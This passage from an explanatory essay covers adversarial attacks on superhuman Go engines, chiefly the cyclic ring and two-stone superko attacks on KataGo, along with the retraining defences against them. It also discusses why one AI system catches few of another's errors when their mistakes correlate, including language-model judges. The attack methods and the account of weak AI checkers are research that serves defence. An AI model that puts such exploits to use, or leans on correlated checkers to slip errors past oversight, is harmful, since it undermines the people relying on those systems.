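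A very early KataGo network also became harder to beat as the attack developed. The team's expert examined its games and found that it made more defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the threatened group. The network didn't seem to evaluate these groups any better.

The trained opponent also made mistakes that KataGo seldom punished. In four of ten games that it lost to KataGo, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let the ring escape, sometimes because its search assumed that KataGo would not defend. Human players who use the attack tend to close off every escape once they have surrounded the ring. This probably helps explain why Pelrine did so much better against Leela Zero, though he is also a far better player, and Leela Zero searched less in his nine games.

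The dispute was therefore partly about two different things, the exact attack and the weakness it exploits. The attack, meaning the trained opponent's habits and learned sequences, hardly transfers, but every engine listed above has shown the weakness, which is a tendency to treat a ring as safe when it isn't. The weakness matters much more for the question of convergence, and the attack's low transfer rate is a poor measure of it.

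The best way to measure the weakness would be to train a new attack against each engine. Nobody appears to have published such a test for Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) ran one in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* on an engine they built with a vision transformer. That engine lost 2.5% of games to the original attack and 78% to a version of the attack trained against it.

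Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues at DeepMind had already developed a similar training method. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), they trained a program to exploit a version of AlphaZero that they had trained separately. In a later version of the study, the program won 90% of Go games when AlphaZero didn't search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits, a setting at which Wang and Gleave's team estimated that AlphaZero was at least as strong as a top professional. Gleave and colleagues regard this exploit as distinct from theirs. If so, the study shows that similar methods can find a flaw in two separately trained engines, but not that the engines share one. The DeepMind paper gives little detail about how its program won, and an early description reminded one reader of the passing attack.

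*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* lists several things besides rings that Go engines tend to misjudge, largely based on discussions with Wu. One is the ladder, a chase in which a group runs diagonally across the board, one forced move at a time, until it meets the edge or a friendly stone. Beginners learn to read ladders early, but many engines get them wrong, sometimes even with thousands of visits. Another is a complicated corner opening known as the Flying Dagger. KataGo handles both better than other engines because Wu supplied its network with the results of a ladder calculation and added many variations of the opening to its training. Without that help, KataGo would probably share more flaws with other engines.

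### Misleading engines with irrelevant stones

Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for a different type of error in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took positions from real games and added one stone, or one stone of each colour, where the addition couldn't affect the result. They checked whether an engine that had chosen a good move in the original position would now choose a terrible one.

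The researchers used KataGo with 800 simulations as a referee to decide which stones were irrelevant. A stone counted as irrelevant if adding it changed the referee's estimate of the winning chances by no more than 10 percentage points. An altered position counted as a success if the engine's new move was at least 50 points worse than the best play, while its original move was still good. In one example, Black can kill a large white group. After the researchers add two irrelevant stones, KataGo saves four of its own stones instead, a mistake that an amateur can see.

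The table shows how often the attack succeeded against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and CGI in 99 games. An attack counts as successful in a game if it found at least one position where the added stones misled the engine's policy output, used without search.

| Engine | One stone at most | Up to two stones |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 70% | 92% |
| Leela Zero | 92% | 97% |
| ELF OpenGo | 93% | 97% |
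| CGI | 87% | 96% |

These figures count an attack on a game as successful if the engine erred in even one of the game's altered positions, of which there were about 600,000 on average. They are therefore not error rates, and the engines may have chosen well in nearly all the positions. Lan and colleagues also searched for misleading positions separately for each engine, so their results show that all four engines are open to this type of error, but not that the same stones mislead all four.

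Search reduced the problem. The researchers tested KataGo with search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. When KataGo ran up to 25 simulations per move, adding two stones could mislead it in every game. At 50 simulations, two stones could mislead it in 13 games, and one stone in only four. Three amateur players who checked a sample of the positions recognised all of the mistakes that engines made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, which were more subtle.

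Part of the cause seems to be that these engines' networks all receive the latest moves as well as the board, and the added stones appear as the latest moves. When Lan and colleagues averaged KataGo's policy over two versions of the move order, their success rate with one added stone fell from 84% to 58% on the AlphaGo Zero games. The shared error may therefore have more to do with how designers present the game to the engines than with how the engines understand Go.

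The two research teams criticised each other's attacks. Lan and colleagues objected that the passing attack, the only one published at the time, would lose under realistic scoring. Wang, Gleave and colleagues pointed out that Lan and colleagues' altered positions imply that the engine has just played a pointless move, and that an attacker who could dictate an engine's moves would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way of steering a real game into the positions they found. The cyclic attack is stronger evidence of a flaw that matters in play, because it steers real games into positions that the engine misjudges.

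## Why do Go engines share this flaw, and can training remove it?

As far as anyone knows, the engines that misjudge rings in the published games share three features, any of which could be the cause. Their networks are convolutional, so each layer carries information only a few points across the board. They learned from games in which large rings hardly ever appear. They also follow the AlphaZero recipe, training mainly against themselves.

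These explanations lead to different predictions. If convolution is the cause, another type of network should evaluate rings correctly, and a convolutional network should misjudge them no matter which games it learns from. If the cause is that rings are rare in the training games, the type of network shouldn't matter much, and adding rings to those games should help. If self-play is the cause, an engine that learned from human games should do better than one that played only itself. In self-play, both sides wrongly evaluate the same rings as safe, so neither attacks them, and the results seem to confirm the evaluation.

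### How a convolutional network could miscount

The most detailed explanation comes from Wu, KataGo's creator, who pointed out in a forum discussion in early 2023 that each convolutional layer lets a point on the board receive information only from its immediate neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties under this restriction is to pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

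This works for a line of stones but not for a ring. Suppose 12 stones form a line and each touches one liberty of its own. After 11 or more layers, every stone has received the counts from both ends and has the correct total of 12. If the same 12 stones form a ring, the counts keep going round. After 20 layers, each stone has added 20 liberties from each direction to its own one, which makes 41 instead of 12.

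A network could avoid the error by keeping track of which stones it has already counted, but this is harder to learn and takes up more of its capacity. Ordinary play offers little reward for learning it. Wu estimated that fewer than 0.1% of normal games contain a large ring that isn't already safe for some other reason. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common but fit within a few layers, so they cause no trouble. Wu was over 70% confident in the general explanation.

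His best evidence came from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring but kept the stones inside it surrounded. It did not depend on whether most of the ring's liberties were on the inside or the outside. These edits show that the closed ring triggers the error, but not which calculation inside the network goes wrong.

The engines' mistakes may have more to do with eyes than with liberties. KataGo's network receives liberty counts as an input, so a simple miscount of liberties can't easily explain its mistakes. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero's network, Wu reported that the engines seem to make the same error with eyes. Since two eyes keep a group alive, a network that counted one eye twice on its way round the ring would evaluate the group as completely safe. That would fit the way KataGo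 estimates that it is almost certain to win until the ring is about to be captured.

### An engine without convolution

Wu said at the time that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better. Tseng and colleagues tested this by building a Go engine on a vision transformer, in which a single layer can relate any two points on the board. They otherwise used a training method similar to KataGo's. The engine learned only from its own games, so it can't have inherited the flaw from KataGo's data.

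Training the 16-layer network took 563 days of computing on a single graphics chip, a small fraction of the computing used to train KataGo's networks. *Vision transformer* reports that with 32,768 visits per move, the engine had an estimated rating of 3877 on the scale used for professional players, which is comparable to the strongest humans. With 65,536 visits, it beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and won one of two games against the 4-dan professional Ryan Li.

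The engine still misjudged rings, losing 2.5% of games to the original attack (at 512 visits) and 78% to the retrained one (at 65,536 visits). Pelrine also beat it with a ring. It misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11×11, where information has much less distance to travel.

The flaw therefore doesn't require convolution, though convolution could still make it worse. A transformer doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour, but it could also learn a shortcut that works for ordinary groups and fails for rings. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer would avoid the problem.

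Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared network types more directly in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. They trained two networks on the same million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other had transformer blocks for three of its ten blocks of layers. Both then played the original attacking program in 720 games, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings.

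| Measure | Convolutional network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |
| Error in predicting who would own each point | 2.58 | 1.07 |
| Ladders judged correctly | 59.2% | 80.0% |

The ownership error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual owner of each point, with −1 for White and +1 for Black. A network that predicted 0 for every point would have an error of 1. The convolutional network was therefore often confidently wrong about the rings, while the mixed network was on average about as accurate as one that always predicted 0.

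The type of network made a large difference when the training games were the same. But nobody retrained the attack against the mixed network. The vision transformer lost far more games to a retrained attack, even though it was searching more, so the 23.9% figure may greatly overstate the mixed network's robustness.

The convolutional network had learned from human games and never played itself, but it still lost most of its games from these positions, so self-play isn't necessary for the flaw either. Of the three candidate causes, only the rarity of large rings applies to all the networks that failed, since such rings are rare in human games too.

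This makes the rarity of rings in training games the best-supported common cause, and convolution probably adds to the problem. Self-play could still contribute by repeatedly letting the same misjudgement go unpunished. To measure that, researchers would need to train two identical networks, one on self-play and the other on games against varied opponents, with rings equally rare in both.

### Ladders

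Like the dangerous large rings, ladders (long diagonal chases) require information from far away, but they are much more common. A single stone on the opposite side of the board, called a ladder breaker, can let the fleeing group escape. Ju and colleagues collected 1,655,000 ladder patterns from their million games. Wu estimates that the same number of games would contain fewer than 1,000 of the dangerous rings.

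The researchers froze each network and trained a small added output to predict whether the fleeing group in a ladder would escape. Half of the groups in the data did. The convolutional network scored 59.2%, which is poor even though the scoring understates its accuracy somewhat by counting outputs too close to the middle as wrong. Rarity can't be the main reason for this weakness. The mixed network scored 80.0%, which suggests that local processing is a large part of the difficulty.

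Convolutional networks can nevertheless learn something about ladders without ladder information in their input. Leela Zero's network receives only the stones' recent positions and whose turn it is. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* traced how this network judges ladder breakers by changing activations in different parts of it. One channel, a grid of activations with one number per board point, was far more important than any other. It appeared in almost the earliest layer that could combine information from points so far apart. Training apparently produced a dedicated mechanism for this long-distance pattern.

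KataGo avoids this difficulty in ladders with a separate calculation that Wu built in. This works because each side has few sensible moves in a ladder, so a short calculation can follow them to the end. Rings have no such simple test, because whether a ring survives can depend on the liberties and eyes of several groups at once, and on repeating captures elsewhere.

### Adding rings to KataGo's training

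For rings, Wu changed the training games instead. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from handwritten positions based on the cyclic attack. As players found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, he added more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent.

After two months, Wu reported a dramatic shift in the network's evaluations of many of these positions, with further improvement from one network to the next. This supports the view that rings had been too rare for the network to learn, because adding such a small share of games would hardly have mattered if it had already seen many rings. By the end of 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original attacking program.

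But Tseng and colleagues could still train new attacks. They started from a version of the attacking program that had already learned to beat a partly defended KataGo, and trained it against KataGo's December 2023 network. It won 65% of games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training. The researchers then trained another attack against its May 2024 network. This attack used a longer and larger ring, and won 75% of games at the same number of visits.

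More search helped these defended networks, but at 65,536 visits the December network still lost 27% of its games and the May network lost 56%. Each network faced a different opponent, so the higher figure doesn't mean that KataGo had become weaker at handling rings. Both figures are below the 72% of games that the original program won against an undefended KataGo with 10 million visits, so the extra training made KataGo harder to beat.

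### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

Handwritten positions cover only the rings that someone has thought of. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried to automate the process, starting with the undefended KataGo network and the original attacking program. In each of nine rounds, they did the following:

1. They trained KataGo with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacking program and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate against the attack levelled off.
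2. They froze the new KataGo network and trained the attacking program against it, until the program won most games at a chosen level of search or used up its computing budget.

The first step took much less computation. Over the whole experiment, training the attacks took 18 times as much as training the defences. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attack at 256 visits. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes the ease of defending against any fixed attack as the one positive sign in the results.

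With at least 16 visits, the defended networks usually beat all the earlier attacks as well as the latest one, probably because their training data still included games from every previous round. They therefore avoided a failure that another commenter had described in the forum discussion where Wu set out his explanation, in which KataGo would learn to avoid rings in one corner, lose to rings in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. But the networks did not learn a rule general enough to cover the next ring.

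The table shows how the final network and KataGo's own defended networks performed against programs trained to beat them. The last column gives the compute used to train the attacking program as a share of the compute used to train the defended network. Both amounts include the training of any earlier version that the program or network started from.

| Defended network | Attack | Visits per move | Attack's win rate | Relative training cost |
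|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
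| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |

The separately trained attack is the fairest test of the nine rounds, because the researchers developed it without access to any of the intermediate networks. They started from an early version of the original attacking program that had not yet learned to build rings, and the new attack still ended up building one. It succeeded at 512 visits, so the defence was far from complete. The nine rounds did help, though, because the attack failed at 4,096 visits, where the original program had won 97% of games against the undefended network.

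The defence also made KataGo weaker in normal games. With both at 4,096 visits, the network it started from beat the final defended network in 66% of games. KataGo's own developers used a much smaller share of special games, and their networks kept getting stronger.

Humans can easily stop all of these attacks. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against the rings almost every time by capturing the weak group inside before losing the ring around it. The variations that defeat a retrained network, such as a smaller inner group, barely affect how hard the attack is for a person to stop.

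### The two-stone gift

The attack in the table that doesn't use a ring exploits the superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. KataGo plays a pointless move that lets the attacking program capture two stones. Normally KataGo could capture one stone in return, but here that would repeat an earlier position, so it is illegal. The attacking program arranges the surrounding stones so that capturing the two stones also rescues a group that had been dead, and KataGo's position collapses.

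The mistake is surprising because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input marking the moves they forbid. The gift also would not have helped KataGo even if the recapture had been legal. But superko seldom decides a game, so the network's training probably included few cases in which this familiar sequence was dangerous. If so, the mistake has a similar cause to the ring problem, although the two look nothing alike on the board.

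The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues estimate this KataGo network becomes superhuman. With more search, its win rate fell faster than the ring attacks' did. A short search can probably expose the mistake because the punishment comes within a few moves, whereas a ring can be beyond saving many moves before its capture. The gift attack is also harder for people to use. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo at one visit per move, but *Adversarial policies in Go* notes that it requires more precision as visits increase.

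### Do defended engines still share flaws?

Retraining can remove a particular flaw from one engine and leave it in others. For example, the vision transformer lost to Ryan Li in a game where he played the Flying Dagger opening, which it misplayed as earlier engines had. Its training did not include the variations that Wu had added to KataGo's training. Li agreed to avoid the opening in the second game, and the transformer won.

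The defended engines all seem to misjudge rings, but they differ in which kinds they misjudge. The attack on the May 2024 network uses a large, oblong ring, while the one from the ninth round tends to involve a very small group inside the ring. The attack on the transformer fills most of the board with stones. These differences don't prove that each engine has a separate flaw, because a program that finds one winning method gains little by searching for others. The transformer might also misjudge the large rings that KataGo misjudges, if an opponent could get it to build them.

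Trying each attack on several networks would settle this, and the nine rounds provide some evidence of this kind. The last attack beat all the earlier defended networks, even at high visit counts, so they all shared the weakness it exploited. But each of those networks had developed from the one before. Attacks have transferred poorly between KataGo networks of different designs, possibly because the networks misjudge different rings or because they play different moves leading up to them.

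It is also unclear whether the gift is a new flaw or an old one. The researchers found it in a defended network, but they had deliberately started the search from a program that did not yet build rings. The flaw may have been in KataGo all along and gone unnoticed because the cyclic attack worked better. If it arises because superko rarely matters, other engines trained under that rule might share it.

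### KataGo since 2024

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge, but he still considers the research problem unsolved. The outcome of a fight around a ring depends on many details, including the number and size of the eyes and which liberties the groups share. KataGo needs enough examples to cover most combinations of these details, whereas a person can often learn the idea from a few.

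The networks have changed a great deal since the last published attacks. KataGo introduced a larger convolutional design in May 2024 and released its first transformers in the summer of 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells game analysis, reports much stronger play with the same amount of search and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but it doesn't mention rings.

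No published study appears to have trained an attack against these transformers, or against any KataGo network released after May 2024. The mixed network's results give some reason to expect the transformers to make fewer mistakes with rings, as do the ring positions added to KataGo's training over the years. But the earlier vision transformer also seemed resistant until the researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

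Nobody seems to have located the flaw inside a network. Researchers could test Wu's explanation directly with the methods used to find Leela Zero's ladder channel. They could look for activations that track a group's eyes and check whether the count keeps growing as it passes around a closed ring of stones. They could then repeat the test on a transformer to see whether it makes the same mistake in the same way as a convolutional network.

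## Can engines be made to differ, and can one predict or check another?

Training a Go engine against known attacks repairs one engine at a time. Another approach is to train several engines to play differently, so that one may handle a position another gets wrong. How much engines differ also affects how well one engine can predict or check another.

### Rewarding players for being different

Zahavy and colleagues, who tested AlphaZero on fortresses, also trained a team of AlphaZero players that share one network. An extra input selects the player, so the same parameters produce a different policy for each one. The largest team had ten players and trained on the same number of games as one ordinary AlphaZero.

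To measure difference, the researchers recorded where every piece stood and which castling moves were still available. They wrote this as a list of numbers φ for each position, and ψᵢ is the average of φ over player i's games. If player j is the one whose average is closest to player i's, player i receives

diversity reward = (1 − (‖ψᵢ − ψⱼ‖ / ℓ)³) · [φ · (ψᵢ − ψⱼ)]

The part in square brackets is high for positions more typical of player i than of player j. The first factor is positive when the two players are closer than the target distance ℓ, which pushes them apart, and negative when they are farther apart than ℓ, which pulls them back together. Most players trained on a mixture of this reward and the result of the game, but player 0 trained only to win.

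The players developed different habits. One often placed its king's bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled later than the rest, sometimes on the queenside. But in 3,233 opening positions, the team produced an average of only 2.45 different moves per position when each player ran 400 simulations, and 1.65 with 100,000. The players still often chose the same move partly because they were rewarded for differing in where the pieces stood over whole games, not in which move they chose in a particular position. The drop with more search could mean that stronger play leaves less room for variety, or that the players had learned to differ only at 400 simulations, the number used in training.

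To solve a puzzle, every player searches the position and a rule then picks one player's answer. Choosing the player with the highest evaluation favours players that are too optimistic, so the researchers mainly used a "gap" rule, which takes the players whose evaluations are close to the highest and picks the least optimistic of them.

With teams of five, this rule solved about 11 percentage points more of the 200 general puzzles that were hard for engines than player 0 did, and with a team of ten and a hundred times as much search, it solved 9 points more. On the fortresses and similar positions, the teams of five gained 3 points and the team of ten gained nothing. A team does several searches where player 0 does one, which could explain some of the improvement. But in a separate test on Lichess puzzles, a diverse team still solved more than player 0 when player 0 searched as many times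 as the team did.

The team found more solutions than it used. It scored higher when the researchers counted a puzzle as solved if any player had solved it, but the team couldn't select solutions this way in practice because it would need to know the answer already.

In games against ordinary AlphaZero from 74 opening positions, player 0 was about 30 Elo stronger and the team was about 50 Elo stronger. Always choosing the best player for each opening would have given 60. The team's figure should be treated with caution because the researchers chose the player using the results of hundreds of other games from the same opening, rather than by searching the position. Those results wouldn't be available for a new position.

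Engines can also complement each other without a diversity reward. A team of three ordinary AlphaZero networks from separate training runs solved more puzzles than one alone, so different random starts can produce somewhat different blind spots. Three diverse teams combined solved even more, but they had 15 players instead of three.

### Search habits that remain in the network

Engines could also differ because their searches differed during training. In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small AlphaZero-type networks for Go and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row. In some runs, a handwritten module steered the search towards urgent moves, such as saving stones that were about to be captured. The network never received the module's output, so the module could affect it only by changing which moves the search preferred, and therefore which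 games and targets the network learned from.

The researchers then switched the module off and tested positions that required a particular defence. Networks trained without the module defended correctly in 13.8% of the Gomoku positions and 0.6% of the Go positions, compared with 26.3% and 33.8% for those trained with it. The networks had therefore learned some of the defence from training with the module, but most of the skill remained in the module, since switching it back on raised all the scores to nearly 100%. What they learned was also mostly limited to familiar shapes. In one Gomoku run, the network trained with the module defended correctly in 17.3% of positions with familiar shapes, and the one trained without it in none. With new kinds of shape, the figures were 4.5% and 3.2%.

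These were very weak players. The Go networks learned from only about 1,300 games each, so the effect may be much larger or smaller in a superhuman engine. But if strong engines pick up habits in the same way, the Lc0 runs may agree so often partly because they all trained with the same search.

### Why cooperative games allow more arbitrary habits

Arbitrary habits matter much more when players share a score than in zero-sum games like chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one player can show a partner a red or a blue signal, and the partner must then play or discard a card. One pair might learn that red means "play", and another pair that blue does. Both pairs do equally well, but if they swap partners, whoever receives a signal does the opposite of what the sender meant. The philosopher David Lewis called such a regularity a convention. It solves a coordination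 problem with several equally good solutions, and it persists because nobody gains by abandoning it alone.

Perfect players of a two-player zero-sum game need no such agreement, because each has a strategy that guarantees at least the game's value against any opponent, including one from a different training run. An opponent also has no reason to follow a convention that puts it at a disadvantage. Separate runs can still prefer different moves, as AlphaZero's did in the Ruy Lopez, but neither loses anything if the moves are equally good.

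Imperfect players are less safe. In Go self-play, both sides left large rings alone, and this worked rather like a convention until an outside opponent broke it.

In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and they can give only a limited number of hints about colour or number. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, measured how much players communicate beyond the literal content of these hints. For each card played, they calculated the exact probability that the play would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. They then compared this with what happened:

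convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

For example, the most advanced agents had come to use a colour hint to mean "play this card". When they played a card immediately after a hint about its colour, the predicted failure rate was 41.1% but the actual rate was 0.8%.

Fukushima and Puphal compared five separately trained agents at each of several levels. The gap was similar from run to run in common situations, and differed widely only in situations that made up less than 1% of plays. After a repeated colour hint, for instance, it ranged from 31.5 to 52.4 percentage points among the most advanced agents. Rare situations probably have so little effect on training that each run can settle on something different. Rarity doesn't always lead to differences, since the Go engines all misjudged rare rings in the same way.

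The Hanabi runs' training method was designed to limit arbitrary conventions, which helps explain why the runs agreed. The first-level agent learns to read hints literally, and each later level builds on the one before, so separate runs start from the same interpretation. Agents from different runs could also play together, whereas agents trained by ordinary self-play often fail with unfamiliar partners. Mixed pairs from levels 2 to 5 averaged between 22.8 and 23.8 points out of 25, compared with about 24 for a top-level agent playing with a copy of itself.

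### Predicting a move and predicting a win

Most people can't predict a world champion's next move, but they can predict that the champion will beat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). A weak player guessing Kasparov's move can only pick the best move they can find, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. Believing that Kasparov is the better player changes only their prediction of who will win.

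*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, argues that as a program becomes more intelligent than we are, we become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. If you could predict every move Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue.

The article illustrates the difference with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. Your prediction of the next move is the same for both players, but you would expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you considered very unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas the same move by RandomBlue is probably a mistake. Your beliefs about the result therefore contain information that your move-by-move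 predictions leave out.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the creators of a superhuman chess program give up the ability to predict its exact moves "without machine aid", which leaves open using a second engine to predict them. A closely related engine works best. Separate Lc0 runs chose the same move about three-quarters of the time, far more often than Lc0 and Stockfish did. But with 75% accuracy, the chance of predicting ten moves in a row is only about 6%, if the predictions succeed or fail independently.

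Predicting the winner before a game usually requires only the players' ratings. A second engine becomes useful once the game has started, because its evaluation may show that the stronger player is already losing. An engine very similar to that player is a poor choice, since it may misjudge the same positions. During a cyclic attack on KataGo, for example, another engine with the same weakness would probably also evaluate the position as winning for KataGo. The ratings would wrongly predict a KataGo win too, because the attacking program plays at novice level.

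Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a strong player's skill extends to the situations that will come up. He compares predicting a win to trusting a friend to drive you to the airport in a city you don't know. You don't need to predict any of the turns, but your friend has to know the city. An attack like the one on KataGo steers the game into positions the engine hasn't learned to handle.

Arbital points out that the uncertainty about moves can disappear when a domain is simple enough for people to know the best play already. Knowing the correct result isn't always enough to predict a move. An endgame tablebase can prove that a perfect player will win a position, but if several moves win, it doesn't show which one that player will choose.

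### When a second engine catches an error

Suppose that one engine chooses a move in each of 1,000 positions, and a second engine judges whether the move preserves the correct result. The first engine errs in a share a of the positions and the second misjudges a share b. The number of bad moves that slip through depends on how often both err, which is the joint error rate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula:

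joint error rate = ab + ρ · √(a(1 − a)) · √(b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two engines' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent. In the table, the first engine errs in 50 of 1,000 positions (5%) and the second in 10%. A false alarm is a good move that the second engine rejects.

| Correlation of errors | Joint error rate | Bad moves caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
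| 0 | 0.5% | 45 of 50 | 95 |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25 of 50 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 12 of 50 | 62 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0 of 50 | 50 |

If the two engines' errors are independent, the second engine catches 90% of the first's bad moves, even though it is less reliable. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only about a quarter of those moves, and about five in six of its alarms are false. Someone would then need another way to decide which engine is right, such as a much longer search.

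A checker's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If the second engine erred in only 3% of positions, it would catch 30 of the 50 bad moves at a correlation of 0.5, compared with 25 for the less accurate engine at a correlation of 0.3. Choosing the most different checker could therefore be a mistake if it is also much weaker.

The second engine should evaluate the first engine's move, not just check whether it would have chosen the same one. If Lc0 and the 2019 version of Stockfish had raised an alarm whenever they chose different moves, they would have done so in about half of all positions, mostly without good reason.

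Nobody appears to have published the correlation between two superhuman engines' errors, but known failures suggest which engines could check others. Stockfish could have corrected Lc0 on Plaskett's puzzle, but Leela Zero would be a poor check on KataGo's judgement of rings of stones. In an endgame with few pieces, a tablebase is a better check than any second engine because it makes no errors.

### Shared errors in language models

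Researchers have measured shared errors much more thoroughly in language models than in game engines, partly because developers often use one language model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one set, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

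Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. When a model graded others, it marked their wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it tended to overrate models less accurate than itself.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. They converted the average correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges:

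effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table gives the results for 400 pairs of responses. "Leading models" are the three Gemini models together with the three from other companies.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
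| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula for joint errors, one of them would catch only about 40% of another's mistakes. Adding small models made the group more independent, but the larger group's majority vote was less accurate than the original three's.

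Difficult questions could explain some of the shared errors. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each pair, and the correlation between leading models hardly changed. However, leading models may find different pairs hard. Wrong reference answers could also contribute, because good judges will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. A few such cases would have a large effect on the correlation between judges that are right 92% of the time.

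Pairing models from different families may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues fitted probes to the activations of 15 open models to detect whether the models treated a statement as true. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false statement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The individual models' accuracy mattered as much as the correlation.

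With a group of models, as with the AlphaZero team on puzzles, someone has to pick out the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

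Choosing among models can't help on a question that all of them get wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. That is about two and a half times the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though it is based on only 17 problems. Low correlation between pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that a large group has no shared blind spots.

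### What carries over from games

The formula for joint errors applies to any two systems, and so does the need to weigh a checker's independence against its accuracy. Fluri and colleagues used contradiction checks on chess engines, and Gorbett and colleagues extended the idea to pairs of language models. If two models both answer that one number is smaller than another and also that it is larger, both must be wrong in one of those answers, which can be shown without an answer key. The check misses cases in which both models consistently give the false answer.

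The causes of agreement carry over less well to language models. A chess or Go engine can learn from exact rules and the results of its own games, without human examples. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human text, which contain the same misconceptions and gaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) names this overlap as one possible reason why forecasting errors by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Those figures probably overstate the models' similarity, because an event that nobody could have foreseen pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, even if they reasoned independently.

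Two language models from different companies are therefore more like Lc0 and a Stockfish version trained on Lc0's data than like two KataGo runs from scratch. Their shared errors are a serious problem for anyone who uses one to check the other, but they are weak evidence that intelligent systems converge on their own. Errors are also easier to identify in games, because the rules determine who won and tablebases give the correct result for many endgames, whereas the correct answer to a legal question or the better of two responses depends on human judgement.

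But removing the shared text might not make language models' errors independent. KataGo and Leela Zero learned mainly from separate sets of self-play games, yet both misjudged rings.
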